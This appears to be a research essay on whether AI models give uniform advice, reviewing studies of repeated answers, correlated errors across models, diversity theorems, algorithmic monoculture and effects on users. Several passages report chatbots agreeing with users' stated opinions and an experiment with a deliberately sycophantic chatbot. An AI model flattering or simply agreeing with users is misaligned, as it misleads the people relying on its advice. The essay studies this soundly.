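Advice can be bland for at least three reasons, and only one of them is a collapse of the model's distribution. A developer may also train a model to avoid taking sides on contested topics. Or the model may simply agree with the user. Changing the prompt helps to tell these apart:

| Cause | The same question repeated | The user states an opinion | The user insists on one recommendation |
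|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | The same position | The position stays the same | The usual position |
| Reticence | A balanced reply or a refusal | The reply stays balanced | A refusal, or a view that the model had withheld |
| Agreement | Often the same position | The position follows the user's | The user's position |

Real models can combine all three. Reticence is a decision about what an assistant should disclose, and it doesn't tell us what the model would recommend if it were willing to. Reticence makes sense for abortion, where people disagree mostly about values, but much less sense for a choice between two boilers. In the studies of strategy and policy, the models did make recommendations, so reticence can't be the main reason for the results.

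Nehring and colleagues measured how often five chatbots, all now long out of date, agreed with opinions they were sent. They rewrote 333 tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism as plain statements of opinion, sent them to the chatbots, and classified the replies. On average the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.63 to 6.22 for individual models. In one exchange, ChatGPT said it had to be impartial, then rejected the user's generalisation about religious people, so a reply can take a position even when it claims to be impartial.

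A model can also appear diverse by agreeing with its users. Suppose a hundred users each state their opinion, with 50 holding A, 30 holding B and 20 holding C, and the model agrees with all of them. Its answers are then distributed exactly like the informed writers', with a collision ratio of 1.00, although it has exercised no judgement. Anyone measuring variety in real conversations therefore needs to remove the users' opinions first.

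### Judging research proposals

Specialist work provides a harder test of judgement, because experts can sometimes agree that one option is better even when no program can check it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten experienced AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final set has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

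Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. Of the 19 models, the best, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time, and the worst 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so most of the models did no better than chance. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 matched the label more often, 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

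The human figure comes from cases chosen to be clear. Before the discussions and the selection of confident judgements, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. TASTE therefore shows that most models can't predict experts' choices where the experts agree, but it doesn't show that experts reliably know which research is worth doing.

A low score is evidence that a model makes errors, but it doesn't by itself show that the model agrees with other models. When there are only two options, a model that scores 50% might make the same choices as every other model or might be guessing. Some of the errors in TASTE look like guessing. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals, a model's stated probability shifted by an average of as much as 25 percentage points.

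Other errors were systematic. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Held-out researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of these, but when the models could see the question, 16 of the 19 scored 36% or lower, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Their written justifications suggest that they did badly because they often preferred the proposal that answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to concentrate on that. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. Models from several companies seem to share this mistake, though 18 pairs is a small sample and every model saw the same ones.

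The result most relevant to premise 3 comes from Baig and colleagues, who asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and easier to carry out. The models' novelty ratings correlated with human experts' choices at 0.36 to 0.51, so the models could identify the kind of novelty that experts valued. But those ratings had almost no relation to the models' own choices (−0.22 to 0.12), so the models gave novelty little weight when choosing. Their choices followed their importance ratings instead (0.56 to 0.83), which correlated only weakly with the experts' choices (0.07 to 0.23). If the same holds for other kinds of advice, a model might have learned position C and still seldom recommend it.

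*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares whole populations of ideas, much as distributional pluralism does. Model agents read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compares with the papers each community published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching those papers. The agents were better at finding where a field was heading than at choosing the concrete approaches researchers went on to pursue. This shows that the agents' range of proposals differed in substance from the human one, though a mismatch isn't always a fault, because the best idea may be one that nobody in the field has tried.

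## Whether different models give the same answers

Someone who suspects that an assistant gives everybody the same advice can ask another company's assistant. Under Premise 4, this will add little, because other models narrow in the same way. In the study of strategic advice, GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly favoured the same fashionable options, which supports the premise, but the study covered only seven choices. Most of the evidence comes from lighter requests, such as for metaphors or the names of trees, or from test questions with known answers.

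### Metaphors for time

*Artificial Hivemind* collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot. It tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each of the 25 answered 100 of the requests 50 times each at a temperature of 1. The average embedding similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between answers from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

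Some answers matched word for word. Two models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success, although both were Qwen models from the same company. Models from different companies also shared phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used in advertisements for phone cases. In the best-known example, the 25 models wrote metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, their answers seemed to form two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

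A similarity of 0.8 is high compared with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but the paper calls that range only a reference for the scale. For a stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues used answers shared by the original researchers to compare responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically score about 0.7. Despite their different ideas, 20% passed 0.8 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 32% did when a clustering program sorted them.

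Some of the effect remains after this test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity score above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share among pairs with different ideas. But both answers in each of those pairs came from the same model, so the excess shows that individual models repeat themselves. The lowest average similarity between different models is about the same as that between answers with different ideas. The similarity scores are therefore much better evidence for premise 2 than for premise 4.

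The metaphors themselves are better evidence of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of their 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (some answers offered several comparisons). Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. Both sets have one dominant comparison and many rare ones rather than two clusters.

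This refutes the description of two clusters, but it makes the agreement on rivers look stronger. If 90.2% of answers mention a river, two answers drawn at random will both mention one 81% of the time. Time was a favourable example for the original paper, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They also reject the original paper's conclusion that the remedy must come from training, but they do not claim that models' answers are diverse.

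Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a crowd of people might do so almost as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Agreement in the One-Word Census

The census, which also includes a human comparison, collected answers from 105 models in 96 categories. In 28 of those categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. The models named the Sahara in 99% of answers about deserts, Everest in 96% of answers about mountains, and a hammer in 95% of answers about tools. The top answer made up 58% of replies in the median category, but only 23% for virtues, where it was honesty. It averaged 64% among the 87 models from major labs and 56% among the other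 18.

Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with the word lists from American undergraduates. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The models also rarely gave some answers that were common among students. Oranges made up 14% of the fruits the students named, but only 3 of the 828 the models named.

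The pooled figures count several answers from each model but only one from each student, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer won 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. Almost all the models' votes (92%) went to answers that at least one student had given, so the models' answers mostly fell within a small part of the human range.

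Comparing only each model's most common answer can exaggerate agreement. If ten models each gave answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, A would be the most common answer for all ten, but a user who asked each model once would probably get B or C from some of them. The pooled figures better reflect what such a user would see, and they also show a large gap between models and people.

The experiment isn't matched, because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh took the first one. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers and widened the gap. Premise 4 is well supported for trivial choices like these.

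Models that avoid the most popular answer tend to pick the same alternative. When they named an inventor other than Edison, they chose Tesla 95% of the time. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and broccoli 83% of the vegetables other than carrots. If our three positions followed the condiment pattern and the models gave A 90% of the time, they would give B 9.1% of the time and C at most 0.9%. A user who asked many assistants and discarded the most common answer would be left mostly with B.

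Using models from different companies seems to make answers slightly more varied. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared unusual answers, allowing for how often each model avoided the favourite answer and how rare its alternatives tended to be. No pair stood out, but 96 categories are too few to reveal much about any single pair. Grouping the models by family gave a clearer result. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers was from the same family, compared with 43 expected from those two tendencies alone.

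### What makes a model distinctive

Individual models still differ considerably. Average surprisal ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% were unique to it. Some of those were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, but 15 of the 22 that Parikh checked were valid.

The most distinctive models were mostly those that had been lightly post-trained or tuned to have a persona. Persona-tuned and community-tuned models averaged 2.50 bits and small open models 2.33, compared with 1.54 for leading American models and 1.59 for models from Chinese labs. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning moves models towards typical answers, although the groups also differ in size and age.

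Scoring only each model's most frequent answer shows how much of this comes from stable favourites and how much from wide sampling:

| Model | Surprisal of all answers (bits) | Surprisal of the most frequent answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 3.10 | 1.98 |
| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 | 1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.19 | 1.08 |

Much of WizardLM-2's distinctiveness came from wide sampling. At a requested temperature of 0, its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of all. Claude Fable 5 had stable preferences, naming gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times. Only stable preferences reliably give a user a different second opinion. Even stable preferences can be fairly conventional. Mango, for example, is the fruit that models usually choose when they avoid apple.

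Newer models are not always more alike. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, as did earlier Claude models. Of the later Claude models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the consensus, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed close to it. Across six companies' models, later releases tended to have lower surprisal (correlation −0.27). When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large only with large, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

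Two models with the same pretraining can still give different answers. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base, but their favourite answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. The gap in surprisal between them shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55 at a requested temperature of 0, so about two thirds of it came from wider sampling. DeepSeek had trained v3-0324 partly on the outputs of one of its reasoning models, and made v3.2 through continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe.

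### Recognisable prose and different choices

Different assistants have recognizably different voices. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified which chatbot had written a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy, so word choice alone was enough to identify most answers. Using only the first token of each answer gave about 50% accuracy.

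A distinctive voice can still deliver the same advice. If two models always recommend A and only one of them opens with "Certainly", a classifier can tell them apart every time. Now suppose the classifier sees only the recommended position, and the models give position $i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$. With equal numbers of answers from each, its best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

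If one model recommends A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and another recommends them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, guesses about which model gave a single recommendation can be at most 60% accurate, even though the second model recommends C twice as often. High accuracy on full answers is therefore poor evidence that models choose differently.

Some of the differences go beyond vocabulary. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the answers, and well above chance when it summarized them. Sun and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to give detailed explanations, while Claude was more concise and direct. The study did not test whether the models reached different conclusions.

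Post-training may even make each model's prose easier to recognise. The classifier identified four fine-tuned open models 96.3% of the time and their base versions 87.3% of the time, although the two groups answered different prompts. Post-training could have this effect and still make the models' choices more similar.

### Making the same mistakes

Shared errors matter more than other kinds of agreement between models because they can make a second opinion misleading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language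 Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models should agree when both are wrong, because test writers try to make wrong options tempting. Suppose a question has three wrong options that attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistaken answers. If two models both get it wrong and their mistakes are independent, they will pick the same option with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 54%, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random.

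Differences in question difficulty also make models' errors correlate. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, and half the questions are hard. Each model is then wrong 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent among the easy questions and among the hard ones, both models are wrong on about 15% of all questions, compared with 9% if their mistakes were independent overall. This is equivalent to an error correlation of 0.30.

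Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing. The probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$\Phi(a_i \theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how strongly ability affects the result, and $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. They treat every answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for tempting wrong options. With this adjustment, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

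The models may still not be independent, because the method infers difficulty from their own answers. If every model shares a weakness, the questions it affects will look hard to the method. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated, but correlations emerged as other companies' models were added. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of hidden factors such as difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the larger leaderboard shows some real convergence, with models clustering by developer and family, but that they can't tell from the smaller one.

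A second model that fails on the same questions doesn't help a user, whether the questions are hard for everyone or the models learned the same misconception. But the cause of the shared errors does matter for the claim that training has made models uniform. To test that claim, we need to know how similar people's errors are.

### Comparing shared errors with people's

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions that people had also answered. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the most common one among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is about

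$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} = 2.2$$

Across this and two similar datasets, the figure was 2.2 to 2.5 for models and 4.0 to 5.8 for people. The comparison is slightly biased against the models because the correct answer was defined as people's most common answer. This ruled out questions that almost everybody got wrong, whereas all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the questions in the main dataset. Still, this is better evidence than most, because models and people answered the same questions.

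*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 when they forecast the answers to 568 questions about world events. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. The paper also defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for all three models, their errors can be correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike.

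Correlations between pairs of models can also miss errors that a whole group shares. For example, three models might each be wrong on half the questions, with each pair wrong together on a quarter, as if their errors were independent. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. Or they could never all be wrong together, with exactly two wrong on three quarters of the questions and none wrong on the rest. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but the difference matters to someone who consults all three models.

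Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model missed. On open-ended mathematics problems, which offer no tempting wrong options, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. On multiple-choice science questions the rate was close to zero, but it was 12.7% when Chen asked the same questions without options. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess the right answer, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps that all the models share. But 17 problems is a small sample, and models can fail on the same problem with different wrong answers.

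### Whether stronger models agree more

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. On the smaller leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' statistical model implies that when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation above average. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy, and reports that instruction tuning strengthens it.

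Part of the trend may be a side effect of models improving. As they stop making careless mistakes on easy questions, the errors that remain are on questions with misleading options, and those errors would become more alike even if the models had nothing else in common. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, both studies' measures also showed much less excess agreement. It is safer to say that strong models' remaining errors overlap more than to say that their judgement has become more uniform.

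Asking again may not expose an error that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 advanced science questions and found that when both gave the same wrong answer, they did so with high confidence. This is weak evidence, because they shared a wrong answer on only 12 questions and the overlap was not statistically significant.

Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation, but perhaps not the number of shared errors. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

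$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% reduces that share to 6.3%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured those correlations in 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from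 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

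## What typical advice costs one user and many

Premise 5 is that typical advice is worth less, to one user or to many. For one user, the loss depends on whether the most common good answer is also the best for that person. For many users, it also depends on whether they pool their judgements or compete with one another.

### One user

Someone with an ordinary cold who asks whether to take antibiotics needs the standard answer, which is no. A model that answered differently one time in ten would be wrong more often. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) argues for diverse teams but makes an exception for easy problems, since a firm with a standard engineering problem can just ask an engineer.

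Typical advice does more harm when the right answer depends on the person. Suppose A is the best choice for 50% of clients, B for 30% and C for 20%. A model that recommends A to everybody gives the wrong advice to every client who needs B or C, which is half of them. Choosing at random in the same proportions would be worse, because the advice would suit the client only 38% of the time. Varying the advice therefore helps clients only if the recommendation depends on their circumstances.

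Good advice on business strategy can also lose its value when rivals get it too. Suppose ten shops serve a town where customers who want quality spend 60 million a year and customers who want low prices spend 40 million. Each group divides its spending equally among the shops that cater to it. A shop that knows nothing about its rivals should choose quality, the bigger market. If all ten do so, each takes 6 million and nobody serves the customers who want low prices. With six shops on quality and four on price, each would take 10 million. Even random advice would help here. If a model recommended quality 60% of the time and price 40%, the shops would almost always serve both markets.

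The strategic-advice study fits this case, since the models recommended differentiation to almost every company. But it compared recommendations rather than profits, so it doesn't show how much companies would lose by following the advice.

### When people combine their estimates

Committees, markets and forecasting sites combine many people's judgements. Page's diversity prediction theorem relates the accuracy of the combined estimate to that of the individuals. If $n$ people give estimates $s_i$ of a true value $\theta$, and $c$ is the average estimate, then

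$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-c)^2$$

The squared error of a group's mean estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Their estimates have a mean of 105 and a variance of 350, so the group's squared error is 375 − 350 = 25. Now suppose all three ask the same model and adopt its estimate of 110. The average individual squared error falls from 375 to 100, but the variance falls to zero, so the group's squared error rises from 25 to 100.

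The theorem also implies that the squared error of the average estimate is never larger than the expected squared error of a randomly chosen estimate. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) notes that this advantage holds for many other measures of error, as long as they are strictly convex, which roughly means that doubling an error more than doubles the penalty.

More variety does not always reduce a group's error. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the two terms on the right depend on the same estimates, so changing one usually changes the other. If the third person had estimated 170 instead of 125, the variance would have risen from 350 to 1,400, but the average individual squared error would have risen to 1,800 and the group's squared error from 25 to 400. The theorem also applies only to numerical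 estimates. Positions A, B and C have no average, so a group choosing between them needs a vote or some other rule.

### The effective number of advisers

Advisers who make similar errors add less than their number suggests. In a set of slides, Page breaks down the expected squared error of an average as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-\theta)^2\right] = B^2 + \frac{1}{n}\text{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\text{Cov}$$

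Here $B$ is the advisers' average bias, Var is the average variance of their errors, and Cov is the average covariance between two advisers' errors. Adding advisers shrinks the variance term but does nothing about a shared bias. If there is no bias, every adviser's errors have the same variance, and every pair of advisers has an error correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ advisers are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

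independent ones. This is the formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two. Ten advisers with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent advisers, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1.7. The general point is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

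The same arithmetic applies to people who consult the same model. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that people revising a forecast gave a weight of 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert and 0.65 to advice from a company's AI, although the estimates were imprecise. Their final forecasts were more accurate on average in every set of tasks.

Suppose 100 people make independent, unbiased forecasts with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 20. They then all consult one model, whose typical error is 10 and unrelated to theirs, and give its forecast a weight of 0.55:

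| Forecasts | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 20 | 2.0 |
| After advice | 10.5 | 5.6 |

The advice nearly halves each person's error but almost triples the group's. Together, the 100 people are now less accurate than four independent forecasters with the same individual error. The advice would reduce the group's error only if the model's typical error were below about 3.2. An equally accurate human expert who advised all 100 people would increase the group's error just as much, because people gave the expert's advice the same weight as the model's.

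The damage matters only if somebody averages the forecasts. If the 100 people each use their own forecast to plan their own business, each is better off on average for having asked.

### When people compete using the same tool

A shared tool can also do harm without any averaging. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own independent judgement or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

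Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Suppose also that errors follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. If the factor is 0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm, a firm's own judgement puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm can then expect to hire someone worth:

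| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gets a better result by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and both end up with 61.8 instead of 62.1. With a shared ranking, the firm that hires second gets the candidate ranked second. If the firms judged independently, the second firm would assess the remaining candidates itself and might notice a good one that the first firm missed.

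Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that two firms competing to hire would both choose, even though both would be better off without it. The first condition is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first candidate is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second does better on average when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking.

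The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates if the firms' errors in judging each candidate's value follow a normal or Laplace distribution. But with Laplace errors and 15 candidates, the first condition can fail. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking has no effect.

The loss in the table is only 0.5%, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss is about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They also construct cases where the total value turns negative, because a bad hire can cost more than it produces. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave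 risk to overall welfare, but it leaves open whether the same is true in other models.

Besides affecting total value, a shared tool can shut particular people out. If five firms each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will reject that applicant about one time in 3,000. If they all use one tool with the same error rate, all five will reject the applicant one time in five.

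These results apply to advice when clients compete for something scarce, such as a job, a shop site or an underpriced share, but not to advice about a cold, because one patient's use of the right treatment normally doesn't make it less useful to others.

### Whether diversity can beat ability

The argument that groups think better when their members think differently often rests on Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Sourati and colleagues cite it in their review.

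Hong and Page simulated problem solvers searching a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three step sizes and moves clockwise whenever one of its steps leads to a higher value. When a solver gets stuck, the next one continues from the same point, and the team stops when nobody can improve. They compared teams of the individually best solvers with randomly chosen teams and averaged the results over 50 trials:

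| Team size and longest step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, up to 12 points | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, up to 12 points | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, up to 20 points | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Their explanation is that the best solvers resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places. They sum this up as "diversity trumps ability" and offer a theorem meant to give conditions under which this claim holds.

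In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Thompson objects that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best point, that some solver can improve on any other point, that several copies of one solver do no better than one, and that each solver can be copied without limit. Thompson illustrates the proof with six kinds of solver. Fifty solvers drawn at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always succeed. The best fifty out of 10,000 will all be copies of the best solver, which sometimes fails. This is true but unsurprising, and it has no bearing on whom a company should hire, because a company can't hire fifty copies of one applicant.

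Romaniega agrees, and constructs a similar theorem with different assumptions in which the able group beats the diverse one. According to Romaniega, the original theorem really requires somebody who can make progress where the others are stuck. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and found that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models don't reliably show whether or when it does.

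Thompson reproduced the simulation's results too, but attributes them to randomness instead of diversity, because teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random team. That test uses Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which is a poor one because it compares step sizes by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different. The step sizes of the solvers that Thompson lists explain the results better. The ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes between them, and three of the ten have the same steps (6, 10 and 17) in different orders. The ten random solvers use 19, so the random team checks almost twice as many places before it stops.

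The simulation illustrates a benefit of covering more possibilities, but the randomly chosen solvers were individually nearly as good as the best ones. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the random solvers averaged 85.6 alone, against 87.1 for the best ten. The simulation therefore doesn't support replacing a strong adviser with a much weaker one for the sake of variety.

The assumption about copies also suits language models rather well, though it is absurd for job applicants. Ten copies of a model that always answers A are no better than one. A different model helps only if it can improve on A, and a different answer may not be better.

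### Effects on what people write and think

All this theory assumes that people absorb the model's typical answers. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser reported that ideas from a language model made individual writers' stories more creative but also more similar to each other. Their experiment used a model that is now long out of date, and it tested story ideas rather than advice.

A much larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, led by Zhivar Sourati, found that style became less varied while meaning mostly stayed the same. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers and political speeches. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human-written texts. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50%, but 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for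 similarity of meaning to the original. Computer models that infer authors' personal characteristics from their writing became six percentage points less accurate on average.

This is reassuring about editing, at least by those older models. It is less informative about advice, because the writers had already decided what they wanted to say.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a policy. The participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, yet it brought the average choices of the two opposing groups closer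 together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the groups would move apart. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence but did not push the groups further apart than if they had decided alone.

At least part of the convergence was useful. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and the camps moved closer together when it mentioned a number near the right one. But convergence was about as strong on questions of preference, such as how much to give to a stranger. These have no correct answer, so agreement might mean that people had noticed considerations they had neglected, or that they had adopted the model's view. Participants became more confident that they had chosen well for themselves, which fits either explanation.

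The distance between two camps is also only part of the spread of opinion. Suppose two camps of equal size started one standard deviation apart and moved to 0.78 standard deviations apart. If the variation within each camp stayed the same, the total variance would fall by about 10%, which is noticeable but would leave opinion far from uniform.

Other experiments had mixed results. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases and did not change their belief at all in 22.1%. On a fact-checking task, their beliefs clustered more at the extremes of the scale after they saw the AI's answer. This is an improvement if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, participants share its error with more conviction. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), small groups discussed controversial politics with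 AI-written message suggestions. There was no significant link between how much individuals used the AI and changes in the diversity of opinion around them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for an effect of language models on experienced Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The site's combined forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but movement towards the truth explained the shift, and the variance of the forecasts did not change significantly.

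This is very weak evidence that models don't affect people's opinions. Forecasters made the second set of forecasts only about two months after ChatGPT appeared, and they could not have consulted the models used in the comparison, which came out later. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also measured the variance of combined forecasts across questions, which could stay the same even if individual forecasters agreed more on each question.

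Over time, the habit of asking a chatbot may matter more than any single answer. After using a chatbot for advice for a week, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) felt more comfortable asking it than asking friends, acquaintances or subject experts. In some versions of the experiment, their comfort with asking people also fell. If chatbots replace other advisers, users lose access to independent opinions, even when the chatbot's answers are good.

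### Chatbots compared with a web search

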